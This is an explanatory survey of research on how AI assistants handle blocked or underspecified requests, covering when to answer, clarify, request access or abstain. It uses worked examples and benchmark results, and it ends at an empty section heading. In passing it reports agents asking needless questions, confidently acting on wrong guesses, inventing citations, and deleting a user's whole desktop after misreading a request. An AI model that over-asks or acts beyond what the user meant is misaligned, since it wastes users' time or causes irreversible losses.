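# How a language model should respond to blocked or underspecified requests: answer, clarify, request support, or abstain

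## Requests an assistant cannot simply carry out

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions, edit files and send messages for people. They often receive requests they cannot complete as written. The user may have left out something important, the model may lack access to an account or file it needs, or the answer may not be in any source available to it. Depending on what is missing, the model should go ahead anyway, ask the user what they meant, ask for the access it lacks, or say that it cannot do the job and explain why.

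Suppose an office worker pastes a table of expenses into a chat and writes, "Email Anna the total we spent on travel in June." The table covers June, the address book has one Anna, and the assistant can send email, so it should add up the figures and send the message. If the address book instead has two Annas, one in accounting and one who works for a client, the assistant should ask which one the user means, because a wrong guess could send internal figures outside the company. If there is only one Anna but the assistant lacks access to the mail account, the request is clear, and the assistant should ask for permission to use the account. Finally, suppose the assistant can send email, but the table stops at the end of May and the user has added, "go only by this table." Neither a clarifying question nor a tool can provide the June figure, because the user has ruled out every other source.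 The assistant should say that the table has no June figures and stop.

An assistant can answer a request (in words or by acting), clarify it, request support, or abstain. Support means tools, files, permissions and any other access. The last three responses are deferrals, and a request that calls for one of them is a blocked request.

A stock reply of "I can't help with that" would be useless to the worker with two Annas and to the one who has not connected a mail account. Either could remove the obstacle in seconds, with one word or one click, if they knew about it. When the table stops in May, the stock reply is at least true, but a user who learns that June is missing can look for the June table. *PassiveQA* (2026), a design for answering questions from a fixed knowledge base, includes the reason in its reply. Fixed rules first determine why the system cannot answer, and the model then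 writes a short refusal based on that reason. The user can tell whether the knowledge base lacks the whole topic or only the particular fact. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, similarly says that an assistant that cannot fulfill an instruction should say so explicitly and then try to follow the rest. A worker who had also asked for the May total would still get it.

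### What an assistant has to work with

In the same document, an assistant is whatever the user or developer interacts with. It is built on a language model that has learned to play one participant in a conversation. People sometimes say "agent" for more autonomous deployments, in which the model may take many steps between user messages. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI published a revised version of the document organized around five values, which it introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new text calls the model GPT instead of "the assistant," as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. "Assistant" is still useful as a general term, since every company's models receive blocked requests.

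The developer of an application usually gives the model standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user types anything. These instructions may restrict the assistant to certain sources or forbid follow-up questions. Users often never see them, so they may not know that a rule is blocking their request. Apart from its training, the model can draw only on its context, which consists of the system prompt, the conversation so far, and any files or tool results. Because the context has a limited size, ChatGPT cuts very long conversations down to the newest and most relevant parts. The user may not notice this, and a detail they gave earlier can be lost.

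A tool is a program that the assistant can run, such as a web browser or a mail client. The system prompt lists the available tools and how to call them. To call a tool, the model writes a message to it instead of to the user. The tool's response is added to the conversation, and the model runs again. This repeats until the model writes a message that ends its turn. OpenAI asks for extra care with calls whose effects are hard or impossible to reverse, and gives sending an email as an example. Emailing the wrong Anna is therefore worse than showing a wrong figure on the screen, because the user could still correct the figure.

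How a model responds to a blocked request also depends on its training. A model first learns only to predict the next piece of text. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence of training after this stage. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of example requests with good replies, and developers can include replies that ask a question or say "I don't know." Preference training shifts the model toward the kinds of replies that people judge to be better. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. For mathematics and code, a program can often score the attempts.

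Researchers who measure these responses also use stated confidence, which is the model's own estimate, as a number or a phrase, of how likely its answer is to be right. An assistant can use this estimate to decide whether to answer or hold back, but a low estimate doesn't show what is missing. The user with two contacts named Anna needs a different reply from the user with no mail account, even if the model's confidence is low in both cases.

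A judge model is a second language model that grades the first model's replies, so researchers don't have to read thousands of them. It receives the request and the reply and returns a verdict, such as "yes" or "no" on whether the reply was an abstention. That verdict depends on how the judge's instructions define abstention. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) counts requests for clarification, expressions of uncertainty and remarks that context is missing, so "Which Anna do you mean?" and "I don't know" would both be graded as abstentions.

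### Ambiguous and underspecified requests

People routinely leave things out when they speak or write, as linguists have long observed and *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes. Researchers call the resulting problem ambiguity or underspecification, but they disagree on how to distinguish the two.

*LHAW* (2026), which concerns long tasks, distinguishes ambiguous from underspecified requests by what happens if the assistant proceeds without clarification. An ambiguous request has several valid readings, each leading to a different but possibly complete answer. An underspecified request lacks critical information and cannot be completed without it. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) instead treats ambiguity as a property of the words and underspecification as a property of the words in their context. A request is underspecified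 if the request and everything else available fail to settle which actions the user wants. By this definition, "Email Anna" is underspecified when the address book holds two Annas and fully specified when it holds one.

A third usage is nearly the reverse of the everyday one. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) calls a request underspecified when its aim is clear but its facts are incomplete, and classes doubts about the user's intent as ambiguity. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues that fits this definition, a dog's owner reports a prescription of 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give. The aim is clear, but the dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner has not mentioned. Kirichenko and colleagues avoid the disagreement over terms by keeping two categories, underspecified intent and underspecified context.

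The narrow sense of "underspecified" is the most useful for deciding when to clarify. In this sense, a request is underspecified when it leaves out a detail of the user's intent that the correct result depends on. Every request leaves out countless other details, which do not make it underspecified. The office worker also did not say what greeting to put in the email, but the assistant can simply pick one. A missing fact about the case, like the dog's weight, can also call for a clarifying question if the user can supply it.

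### Lacking information and refusing harm

"Abstain" has an even wider range of meanings. In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) defined abstention as refusing to answer a query and treated it as a spectrum. It included saying "I don't know", offering conflicting conclusions, and declining a request because of potential harm. A reply could also abstain in part, for instance by giving a disclaimer and then a guess.

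The survey put this into a formula. Write *x* for the request and *y* for the response that the model would give. Three functions, each running from 0 to 1, describe the situation: *a*(*x*) is the degree to which anyone could answer the request, *c*(*x*, *y*) is the model's confidence in its response, and *h* is how well the request and the response agree with human values. A further function *r*(*x*, *y*) then gives the degree of abstention:

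- *r* = 1, full abstention, if any of *a*, *c* and *h* is 0;
- *r* = 0, a plain answer, if all of them are 1;
- *r* = *M*(*a*, *c*, *h*) otherwise, where *M* is a rule that the system's designer chooses, such as a weighted average or a threshold.

The scheme brought together previously separate lines of research. Its weakness for present purposes is that *r* is a single number. It is 1 whether the request is dangerous, the model has no confidence in its answer, or the user forgot to say which Anna they meant, so a system that computed only *r* would still have to work out what to tell the user. Wen and colleagues partly recognized this, writing that abstention should not end a conversation but should lead to a question for the user or a search for more data.

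Other researchers have classified refusals by the reason for declining. von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, separated cases where the model should not comply, for reasons such as privacy or the law, from cases where it cannot. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, call the two kinds safety-based and knowledge-based, and observe that they look alike on the surface although researchers have mostly studied them separately. For example, a model could reply "I can't provide that" both to a request for the phone number of a person who does not exist and to a request for the number of someone hiding from a stalker.

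One way to tell abstention from refusal is to ask whether the assistant should comply once it has the missing information. If the June figures appear in the table, the assistant that abstained should send the email. If the stalking victim's number appears in the context, the assistant should still withhold it, because it did not decline for lack of information. OpenAI drew a similar line in 2025 by listing misunderstood tasks and harmful instructions as separate risks. Its example of a misunderstanding is an assistant that deletes every file on a user's desktop when asked to "clean up my desktop". Remedies for misunderstandings include clarifying questions, whereas a harmful instruction may call for refusal.

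A model may be both unable and not permitted to carry out a request. von Recum and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a graphic image that the model's rules forbid, when the model cannot draw at all, and they gave up on making their categories mutually exclusive. Their "cannot" cases include requests that need a program the model has no connection to, requests to fix a bug in code the user forgot to paste, and questions about future events that nobody can know. With the right reply from the model, the user could fix the first two problems, but not the third.

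### Three lines of research

Researchers approached these gaps from three directions. One line of work studied questions that can't be answered from the available information. In a reading-comprehension test, the model gets a passage and a question about it. Wen and colleagues recount that SQuAD 2.0, a dataset from 2018, added questions that the passage does not answer. MuSiQue, a later dataset, included questions made unanswerable by removing the paragraphs that supported the answer. The model had to tell when to answer and when to abstain, but these tests did not involve permission to use a tool.

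A second line of research concerns clarifying questions. AmbigQA, another dataset in the survey, contains questions with more than one possible answer, so a model could sensibly ask what the user meant. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026), a recent example, allows three responses. In its basic version, the model should answer if the question is clear and it knows the answer, abstain if the question is clear and it doesn't, and clarify if the user can resolve the ambiguity by stating their intent, without needing to know the answer. Under the instructions, the model also should not assume access to search or tools, which simplifies the choice but excludes the case of the missing mail account.

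The third line of research deals with tools and the limits of what a model can do with them. *Don't Start What You Can't Finish* (Unlu, 2026) places several benchmarks here, including T-Eval, which measures tool use step by step, and CAR-bench, which includes situations where a tool is missing. Unlu criticizes all three lines for usually testing "one boundary at a time." CAR-bench is an exception, since Unlu describes it as covering both ambiguity and missing tools.

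This division of labor did little harm when a system only answered questions about a passage, but it can do more harm when an agent has tools. Unlu describes a scheduling agent that commits to sending an invitation without access to a calendar, when it should have asked for access. Another example is a research agent that has no evidence and invents a citation instead of admitting the gap. *AgentAbstain* (2026) adds instructions that lack a critical parameter and verbs that leave the action open, such as "reconcile," which might only mean writing a report. A single assistant can meet all of these problems in an afternoon's work for the same user.

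An assistant also has options that a question-answering system lacks. An assistant choosing between two Annas might search the sent mail, see that last month's travel total went to the Anna in accounting, and proceed without asking the user. A request can also have more than one problem, such as two Annas and no mail account. An assistant that notices only the first problem will ask which Anna the user means, then find that it cannot send the email to either.

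## The four responses and the missing element that defines each

An assistant with two Annas in the address book and no mail account has to work out what it lacks before it can choose a reply. Unlu's April 2026 paper builds its definitions on that step. It describes a task by four elements:

- *u*, the request;
- *e*, the admissible evidence, which is the information the assistant may draw on;
- *z*, the support available to the assistant;
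- *κ* (the Greek letter kappa), the environment rules, which are explicit limits such as "use only this table" or "no follow-up questions."

Evidence (*e*) and support (*z*) can be hard to tell apart. For example, a spreadsheet the assistant can open is support, and the figures it finds there are evidence.

A task is solvable if the assistant can complete the request correctly with the available evidence and support, within the rules. Correctness matters because a language model can nearly always produce some answer. If an assistant must choose between two people named Anna, it may guess the right one, but the task is not solvable because the assistant has no way to tell which Anna the user meant.

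For an unsolvable task, the next step is to look for a repair, meaning a single addition that would make the task solvable. The scheme allows two. A clarification replaces *u* with a more specific request, *u*′. A grant of support extends *z* to *z*′, for instance by adding the mail account. Neither can override *κ*, so a question that the rules forbid is no repair, and neither is access to a database that the rules exclude. Every task then falls into one of four states:

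- Complete: (*u*, *e*, *z*, *κ*) is already solvable, and the assistant should answer.
- Clarifiable: the task is blocked, but (*u*′, *e*, *z*, *κ*) would be solvable, and the assistant should clarify.
- Support-Blocked: the task is blocked, but (*u*, *e*, *z*′, *κ*) would be solvable, and the assistant should request support.
- Unsupported-Now: the task is blocked and neither repair would make it solvable, so the assistant should abstain.

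Unlike the formula by Wen and colleagues, this scheme ties each state to a particular reply.

### One revenue table, four requests

Unlu's example is a table of a company's revenue that ends at the third quarter. "Revenue" can mean gross revenue (the total from sales) or net revenue (what remains after deductions such as refunds and discounts). Four requests produce the four states: a request for net revenue in the second quarter (Q2), for "revenue" in Q2, for an update to a spreadsheet cell that the assistant has no way to edit, and for revenue in Q4.

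| Request | As it stands | With a clarification | With a grant of support | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net revenue for Q2 | Solvable | Not needed | Not needed | Complete |
| "Revenue" for Q2 | Blocked: gross or net? | Solvable once the user says "net" | Still blocked: edit access does not settle which figure the user wants | Clarifiable |
| Update the spreadsheet cell | Blocked: no edit access | Still blocked: the user's intent is already clear | Solvable once the assistant can edit the file | Support-Blocked |
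| Revenue for Q4, from this table, with no follow-up questions | Blocked: the table ends at Q3 | Still blocked: the rules forbid questions, and "net" would not supply the figure | Still blocked: the rules exclude other sources | Unsupported-Now |

The request to update the cell shows why a state describes the whole task. The assistant has all the evidence it needs, because it can read the right figure from the table, but it cannot update the cell without edit access. A test that checked only its knowledge would not detect this problem. A good reply would ask for edit access and give the figure in the meantime, so that the user could type it in.

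The Q4 request looks much like the others, so a careless assistant could easily report the Q3 figure or extrapolate from the trend. The word "now" in the name of its state matters because the company presumably has Q4 revenue, or will have it, and someone with a newer table could answer at once.

### Hard cases for the definitions

Suppose the user asks the assistant to update the cell with "revenue" for Q2, but the assistant has no edit access and doesn't know which figure the user means. The user could easily fix both problems by granting access and clarifying the request. But no single repair is enough, so the definitions put the request under Unsupported-Now, and an assistant that followed them literally would say that it can't be done.

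Requests in realistic work often lack several pieces of information at once. *HiL-Bench* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 programming and database tasks, in each of which annotators removed or obscured three to five pieces of critical information. Each of these blockers needs its own question, and resolving one never reveals another. The benchmark admits a task only if reference models that cannot ask questions pass it at most 5% of the time and at least one model comes close to 90% once it has all the missing details. Unless several questions count as one clarification, the one-repair rule would assign all 300 tasks to abstention, even though an agent could finish them by asking the right questions.

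Trinh and colleagues avoid the problem by attaching the repair to the blocker instead of the task. For each blocker, they record its type, a description of the gap, and the exact value or clarification that fills it. Unlu's scheme could do the same. A request would then be Unsupported-Now only if no combination of repairs would make it solvable. Unlu deliberately left out tasks whose blockers are discovered gradually, which kept the test simple but limits which tasks the definitions cover.

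In other cases, either repair would work. If the finance department's style guide defines "revenue" as always meaning net, access to the guide would settle the Q2 request just as well as an answer from the user. The request is then both Clarifiable and Support-Blocked, and the definitions give no order of preference.

A request can also change state without a change in its wording. If the user no longer limits the assistant to this one table, and the company keeps Q4 figures in a database, the Q4 request becomes Support-Blocked. If the assistant already has access to the database, the request is Complete. Conversely, adding "no follow-up questions" to the request for "revenue" in Q2 removes the only repair and makes that request Unsupported-Now. The assistant could still report both figures with labels, but whether this completes the request correctly depends on what the user needs the figure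 for. So nobody can sort questions into answerable and unanswerable without also stating the rules.

Users can often lift the restrictions they set. If an assistant replies "The table you limited me to has no Q4 figures", the user can then allow other sources. Unlu does not treat this as a repair and, to keep the four labels distinct, excludes cases in which the user relaxes the request. In ordinary use, an offer to look elsewhere may be the most helpful part of an abstention.

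#### False premises

Suppose the user asks, "Why did net revenue fall in Q2?" and the table shows that it rose. The wording is clear, and the assistant needs no more tools or evidence. Nothing would make the question answerable as worded, so the definitions point to Unsupported-Now. But "It rose" is correct and useful, and most people would call it an answer. One item in Unlu's test has this form, with abstention as the correct label, and Unlu acknowledges a tension between answering helpfully and following the task's rules.

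Other researchers have classified such cases differently. Kirichenko and colleagues count a corrected premise as an abstention. In an example they give their judge model, "Leopards don't have wings" is a proper abstention when the question is whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds. In *AgentAbstain*, when a user says a meeting is at 2 pm but the calendar shows 3 pm, the agent should point out the discrepancy and ask the user to resolve it. Trinh and colleagues also expect the model to ask about contradictions, which make up 22% of their blockers. In one, the user requests statistics on northern California schools but specifically names southern ones.

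Knowing what the user wants done resolves much of this disagreement. A user who only asked why revenue fell needs nothing more after the correction. A user who asked the agent to forward the confirmation for the 2 pm meeting still wants something forwarded, so the agent needs to know whether they meant the 3 pm meeting.

#### What the model knows

Nothing in (*u*, *e*, *z*, *κ*) represents the model's knowledge or its awareness of the limits of that knowledge. This hardly matters when the assistant only has to read a short table. But if a user asks who won a minor local election in 1950 and provides no documents, one model may answer correctly because it learned the answer in training, while another with the same request, rules and tools may not be able to. The formula by Wen and colleagues and the scheme in *What Is a Clarification?* both allow for this difference.

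The gap also affects agents that search for information. *Kaer* (2026), on replanning in systems of cooperating agents, distinguishes two ways a subtask can run out of information. In the first, the agent has read the required input, but the input lacks a necessary value that the agent cannot derive from the rest. In the second, the agent has searched every source it can reach without success and cannot tell whether the information is in a source it can't reach.

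An assistant that has read the whole revenue table knows that Q4 is absent. If it has instead searched a shared drive and found no Q4 figures, the request may be Support-Blocked, if the figures are in a folder it cannot open, or Unsupported-Now, if nobody has compiled them. A test writer knows which applies, but the assistant doesn't, so all it can honestly do is report where it looked and ask whether the user knows of another place to look.

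#### Two changes in one version

Unlu describes each version of a request as a single edit, so that any change in the model's response must come from that edit. But the abstention version of the revenue request both changes the quarter and disables follow-up questions. A model might therefore abstain because Q4 is missing, or only because it can't ask questions.

Without the ban, an assistant could reasonably ask the user for a newer table, which would move the request toward Support-Blocked. A cleaner design would put "use only this table" in all four versions. The user could still say "net" or grant edit access, so the clarification and support versions would keep their states, and the abstention version would differ from the first request only in the quarter it asks about. *AgentAbstain* has a stricter rule for its pairs of tasks, allowing the two versions to differ in only one respect: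 the instruction, the environment or the tools.

### How other schemes divide the same requests

Researchers have proposed other categories. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025), a benchmark of when models should use tools, distinguishes four behaviors: answering directly in text, calling a tool, asking a follow-up question, and saying that the model can't answer. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes three gaps that should make an agent pause before its next action. In a specification gap, the action lacks a required detail. In a verification gap, the agent can't confirm something the action depends on. In an authority gap, the action would create a commitment or make a high-impact change that the user has not explicitly approved.

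*AgentAbstain* has eight scenarios, and Kirichenko and colleagues have six. The table below sorts the categories of all four schemes by what the assistant lacks. The sorting is approximate because some categories cover several kinds of request.

| What is missing | Ross and colleagues | *AgentAbstain* | Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian | Kirichenko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A detail the user can supply | Follow-up question | Missing critical parameter; ambiguous action | Specification gap | Underspecified intent; underspecified context |
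| A tool or other access | Unable to answer | Insufficient tools; critical tool failure | No category | Stale information |
| Approval of an action that is clear and possible | No category | High-stakes action | Authority gap | No category |
| Facts that support the request's assumptions | No category | Conflicting evidence; emergent risk | Verification gap | False premise |
| Any possible correct result | No category | Conflicting constraints | No category | Answer unknown; subjective question |
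| Replies that the scheme tells apart | Text answer, tool call, question, "unable to answer" | Act or abstain | Proceed, clarify, verify, ask for approval, hand off to a person | Answer or abstain |

Ross and colleagues split what Unlu calls an answer into text and tool calls. Every question in their benchmark requires a tool, so a direct text answer is always made up. They also merge requesting support with abstaining, which Unlu treats as separate states. If a student asks for grades and the model only has access to a database of student records, the expected reply is that it cannot answer. The model has no option to say, "I could look this up if you gave me access to the grades." An assistant trained only on these categories would learn to decline when it lacks access, even if the user could provide it.

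Ross and colleagues created questions that call for a follow-up by taking a working tool call, choosing one of the tool's required parameters, and having a language model rewrite the question without it. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also define a specification gap by what the operation requires. A payroll tool might need an employee number, an amount and a reason, and "give Sarah a bonus" supplies none of these.

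With this approach, an ordinary program can check for an empty field before the tool runs, but a full field may still be wrong. In another of their examples, the user wants to give Sarah $500 and the company has two employees called Sarah. If the agent picks one of them and fills in her employee number, a check for empty fields will find nothing missing. The request would still be Clarifiable under Unlu's definition, which depends on what the user meant, but no simple program can check that.

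#### When the obstacle appears

*AgentAbstain* divides its scenarios by when an agent could notice the problem. The agent can recognize five from the instruction and the list of tools: a missing parameter, an ambiguous action, conflicting constraints, a high-stakes action and insufficient tools. The other three appear only after it starts work. A necessary tool may keep failing, tool results may contradict the user or each other, or the agent may discover a danger, such as files marked "do not delete" in a temporary folder it has started cleaning up. Unlu's scheme describes a task at one moment, so a request can look Complete when the agent begins and turn out to be blocked several steps later.

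The scenarios are carefully defined. Tool failure counts only if the agent has no safe way around it. If the tool for forwarding an email is broken, but the agent can read the message and send its text in a new email, it should do that. Conflicting constraints must be impossible to satisfy together, so a user who overrides a usual policy does not create a conflict. In the example of a conflict, a user says they will "go to Paris" on April 20 but asks for a flight that departs from Paris that day, and the agent is supposed to refuse and explain the contradiction. This example is less convincing, because most travel agents would ask whether the user meant a flight to Paris.

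This makes no difference to the scoring. *AgentAbstain* counts both an explicit refusal and a clarifying question as abstention, as long as the agent has not already carried out the action. The benchmark has more detailed reasons for stopping than Unlu's scheme, but it does not check whether the agent's reply fits the reason. An agent that responded to a missing patient name by declaring the task impossible would still pass.

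#### Replies between answering and abstaining

Kirichenko and colleagues sort their questions with a version of the repair test. A question belongs under "underspecified context" if more details would make it answerable, and under "answer unknown" if they would not. This is close to Unlu's distinction between repairable states and Unsupported-Now. Questions about recent events belong under "stale" because the model's training data may be out of date, which web access would often repair.

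Their judge model doesn't use these distinctions when it grades replies. Under its instructions, a clarifying question, an admission of ignorance, an answer to each possible reading, and an approximate answer with a disclaimer all count as abstentions. If a user asks for Q2 revenue, a reply that asks "Do you mean gross or net?" and a reply that gives both figures would receive the same verdict. Giving both figures might save the user a round of conversation, and arguably it completes the request.

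*AgentHabit* (2026), a classification of how agents behave on everyday tasks, separates several of these replies. When information is missing, an agent may ask and wait, ask while doing the work, proceed on an assumption it points out, proceed on an assumption it presents as fact, or leave out the affected part without explanation. In Unlu's scheme, all the versions in which the agent goes ahead seem to count as answers to a blocked request. For the user, "Q2 revenue was this much, assuming you meant net" is much better than the same number without the stated assumption, because the user can quickly spot and correct a wrong assumption. The difference is smaller if the assistant has already sent an email based on the assumption.

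### Permission to act

Unlu's scheme includes permissions in *z*, alongside tools and files. This works well for access, because an assistant that cannot open a mail account will notice an obstacle such as a login page or an error message. *Kaer* has a category for such refusals, in which the agent has a tool but the service behind it rejects the request and retrying will not help. Approval is different because nothing stops the agent. It may have the mail account, the right address and the finished message, and the only question is whether the user wants the message sent.

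*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026), which analyzes authority in high-risk automated systems, draws a related distinction between authorization and approval. Authorization comes from a standing rule that permits, denies or sets conditions on an action, while approval affirms one particular request. A company might authorize its support staff to issue refunds but still require a manager to approve each large one. In Unlu's terms, the standing rule fits into *κ* and the staff's access to the refund system into *z*. If *κ* includes a rule that large refunds need a manager's approval, a large refund is blocked until the manager agrees, and that agreement can count as a grant of support. If *κ* has no rule about approval, the task is solvable, and under the definitions the assistant should go ahead.

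An example from *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) shows the consequences most clearly. A user writes, "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder." The agent could move a generated thumbnail to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, or delete it permanently. The request is the same in both cases, and the agent can do either. Unlu's scheme would classify both tasks as Complete unless a rule specified otherwise. Pochampally argues that a good agent should notice the difference between reversible and permanent deletion.

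Pochampally's scheme also has four responses, but only some match Unlu's. The agent can act, ask for approval, request a missing fact, or refuse for another reason, such as harm. Acting corresponds to answering, and requesting a fact roughly corresponds to clarifying. Asking for approval is a separate response in Pochampally's scheme, but in Unlu's it has to go under requesting support. Pochampally's scheme has no separate response for a missing tool or for information that nobody can obtain.

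Researchers disagree about when an instruction already contains permission. Pochampally compares the same calendar change after an order to move a meeting to 3 pm and after a request to review the calendar and report any conflicts. In the second case, the user asked only for a report, so the agent has reason to ask before changing anything. In an example from Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, the agent should pause for explicit approval even though the user has ordered the action and given the name, amount and reason: "Pay a $5,000 bonus to Sarah Smith for Q4 performance." *AgentAbstain* likewise expects a confirmation when a user asks the agent to post their salary details to a company channel.

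An extra confirmation makes sense when a mistake would be serious and hard to undo, but people soon learn to click through warnings that appear every time. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose two safeguards against this. The organization that deploys the agent decides in advance which actions need approval, so the model need not guess from the user's wording. The agent must also name the specific action and its consequences instead of asking a vague "Are you sure?" Once the user has confirmed, asking again counts as a failure.

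People do not always agree on these categories either. Pochampally asked three computer-science students to label 156 scenarios independently. Their agreement was 0.54 on whether the agent should act and 0.44 on which of the four responses was right, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Twelve scenarios deliberately left out a necessary fact, but a majority of the students chose to request it in only eight of them. Three students are a small group, but their labels suggest that it is easier to see that an agent should stop than to say why. This makes scores for choosing the right kind of deferral less certain wherever the correct label depends on human judgment.

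The reason a model stops still affects whether a reply lets it proceed. In a follow-up experiment, Pochampally let models carry out tasks with tools and replied "Yes, go ahead with that action" whenever one ended with a question. When the model had only asked for permission, it then took the action in 117 of 120 cases. When it had asked for both permission and information, it did so in 75% of cases. "Yes" fully answers "May I delete this file?" but does not specify which of two files to delete.

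## Asking for clarification when the user's intent is missing

An assistant that does not know which of two files to delete should ask a question that the user can answer by naming one of them. The assistant has to notice that the request has several readings with different results, then find a question whose answer shows which one the user meant. Suppose a worker asks the assistant to email Anna but has two contacts with that name. If the assistant asks, "Can you give me more details about the email?", it has noticed the ambiguity but hasn't asked a question that resolves it. The worker may reply with a subject line, and the assistant still won't know which Anna to email.

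*CONTRA* (2026), a method for writing programs from incomplete requirements, follows these steps almost exactly. It generates a broad set of candidate questions and keeps those whose answers would change how the program behaves. It then asks them one at a time, up to a fixed limit, deciding after each reply whether to continue. Checking whether an answer matters is fairly easy with code, because a computer can run two versions of a program and compare the results, whereas an assistant about to send an email has to predict how the results would differ.

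People easily recognize that a request needs clarification when a lot is missing. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), two annotators read 100 requests with details removed, each next to its complete version. Both would have asked a question before answering at least 96% of the requests with a vague intent, and all of the requests that were vague throughout. Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, asked about only 2% of such requests when its prompt didn't tell it to. The annotators could see what was missing, but that advantage hardly explains so large a difference. The model may still have detected the gaps, because models sometimes detect an ambiguity and answer anyway.

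### Gaps that need no question

An assistant that asked about every missing detail would be unbearable, so it needs some idea of which details matter. *LHAW* determines this by experiment. The researchers took tasks that agents could already complete or mostly complete, and removed one or two pieces of information from the instructions. Agents then attempted each shortened version several times without being able to ask anything. The results put the missing information into one of three classes:

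- Outcome-critical: every attempt fails.
- Divergent: some attempts succeed, but the attempts end in different states.
- Benign: every attempt reaches the same successful result, so the agent can evidently work out the missing detail.

The researchers also had to discard some edits that accidentally produced a different task. For example, deleting the age range from a request for all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a valid request for all users. An assistant has no reason to question it, even if the user forgot to type the ages.

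The published collection has 285 variants, drawn from sets of office tasks, code repairs and tasks that combine many tools. Of these, 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. The researchers chose this mix, so it does not show how often real users leave out harmless details. Their procedure also favored details that looked important and hard to guess, which suggests that ordinary requests have a larger share of benign gaps.

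The kind of missing detail also matters. On the tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in at least one of three attempts on 92% of the variants that lacked context, such as the meaning of a piece of jargon, but on only 37% of those that lacked a constraint, such as a threshold or a time limit. The group lacking context was small. Vague wording could be worse than leaving a detail out, because agents that read "the file" often confidently picked the wrong one, whereas they sometimes noticed when a detail had been deleted completely.

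Which class a gap falls into depends on the agents that attempted the task. A missing file name is benign if the agent thinks to list the folder's contents and outcome-critical if it doesn't. Divergent gaps are the hardest to judge because a guess will sometimes work, and whether to guess depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do.

### Asking too much and too little

The researchers then gave the agents a tool for asking questions of a simulated user, another language model that had the removed details and would discuss only those. They compared the agents by dividing each one's improvement in success rate by the number of questions it asked. The table shows the results for four of the five models on 100 variants of the tool-use tasks. Success again means at least one success in three attempts.

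| Model | Attempts with a question | Success without asking | Success with asking | Gain per question, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% | 0.15 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions. Gemini 3 Flash asked questions in only half of its attempts and gained the least. A judge model read the conversations and found needless questions in 38% of those where GPT-5.2 asked any. The most common problem it found with Gemini 3 Flash, apart from poorly constructed or poorly targeted questions, was asking too little.

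On code repair, asking often helped GPT-5.2, which asked in 81% of its attempts and improved from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and stayed at 79%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gain per question can therefore make a model that asks too rarely look better than it is. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest value in the study, 0.24, on the office tasks, where it asked in 18% of attempts and improved by less than five points.

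Instructions easily change how often a model asks for clarification. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 attempts when its prompt described the user as sitting beside it and waiting to help, and 124 when it described the user as a busy executive. It also recovered less of the lost performance with the executive prompt.

The share of vague instructions that an agent questions is a poor measure of whether it asks at the right times, because an agent that questioned every instruction would score 100%. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to clarify, therefore also measures how often its agent decides correctly whether to ask. The agent asked before answering 85.6% of vague instructions, and it decided correctly on 84% of a set that included both vague and complete ones. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed considerably in how often they decided correctly.

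### Ambiguity for a given model

Whether a clarifying question is worth asking also depends on what the model knows. *What Is a Clarification?*, published in October 2026, starts from the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" Sterling Holloway voiced the snake in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one, so the question has two correct answers, a number the paper calls its world ambiguity. Model ambiguity is the number of those answers that a particular model knows and can give. For a model that knows only the 2016 cast, the question has a world ambiguity of two and a model ambiguity of one.

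The paper's method, CircleClar, estimates which answers a model can give using only its replies:

1. The model lists every answer that could be correct, six times over. A judge model merges answers that mean the same thing.
2. For each candidate answer, the model writes a clarified question to which only that candidate would be correct. For Sterling Holloway, the clarified question would specify the 1967 film.
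3. The model answers each clarified question ten times, without seeing the candidate.
4. The candidate survives if it is the most common reply and makes up at least 60% of the replies.

Having the model write a clarified question from each answer, and then answer that question, removes names that it merely guessed. If the model made up a voice actor, no film matches him, so the model is unlikely to give his name again when it answers the clarified question.

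The method counts readings by counting answers, which the paper justifies with three conditions. A valid clarification must have exactly one answer, that answer must also be correct for the original question, and two clarifications with the same answer count as one. If every correct answer has at least one such clarification, answers and groups of clarifications match one to one. Grouping clarifications by answer suits the purpose well, because the assistant would not need to ask which film the user meant if the same actor had voiced the snake in both.

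The model should then abstain if no answers survive, answer if one does, and ask for clarification if two or more do. The clarified versions already name the two films, so they supply most of what the model needs to write its question.

The most debatable rule is that a model should answer directly when only one answer survives. A model that knows only the 2016 cast would reply "Scarlett Johansson" to a user who had the 1967 cartoon in mind. The paper's reasoning is that such a model has no alternative it could act on. But a model may know that the 1967 cartoon exists without knowing its cast, and it could then mention which film its answer refers to. CircleClar does not count readings that a model recognizes but cannot answer, a limitation listed in the paper.

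#### How well the method works

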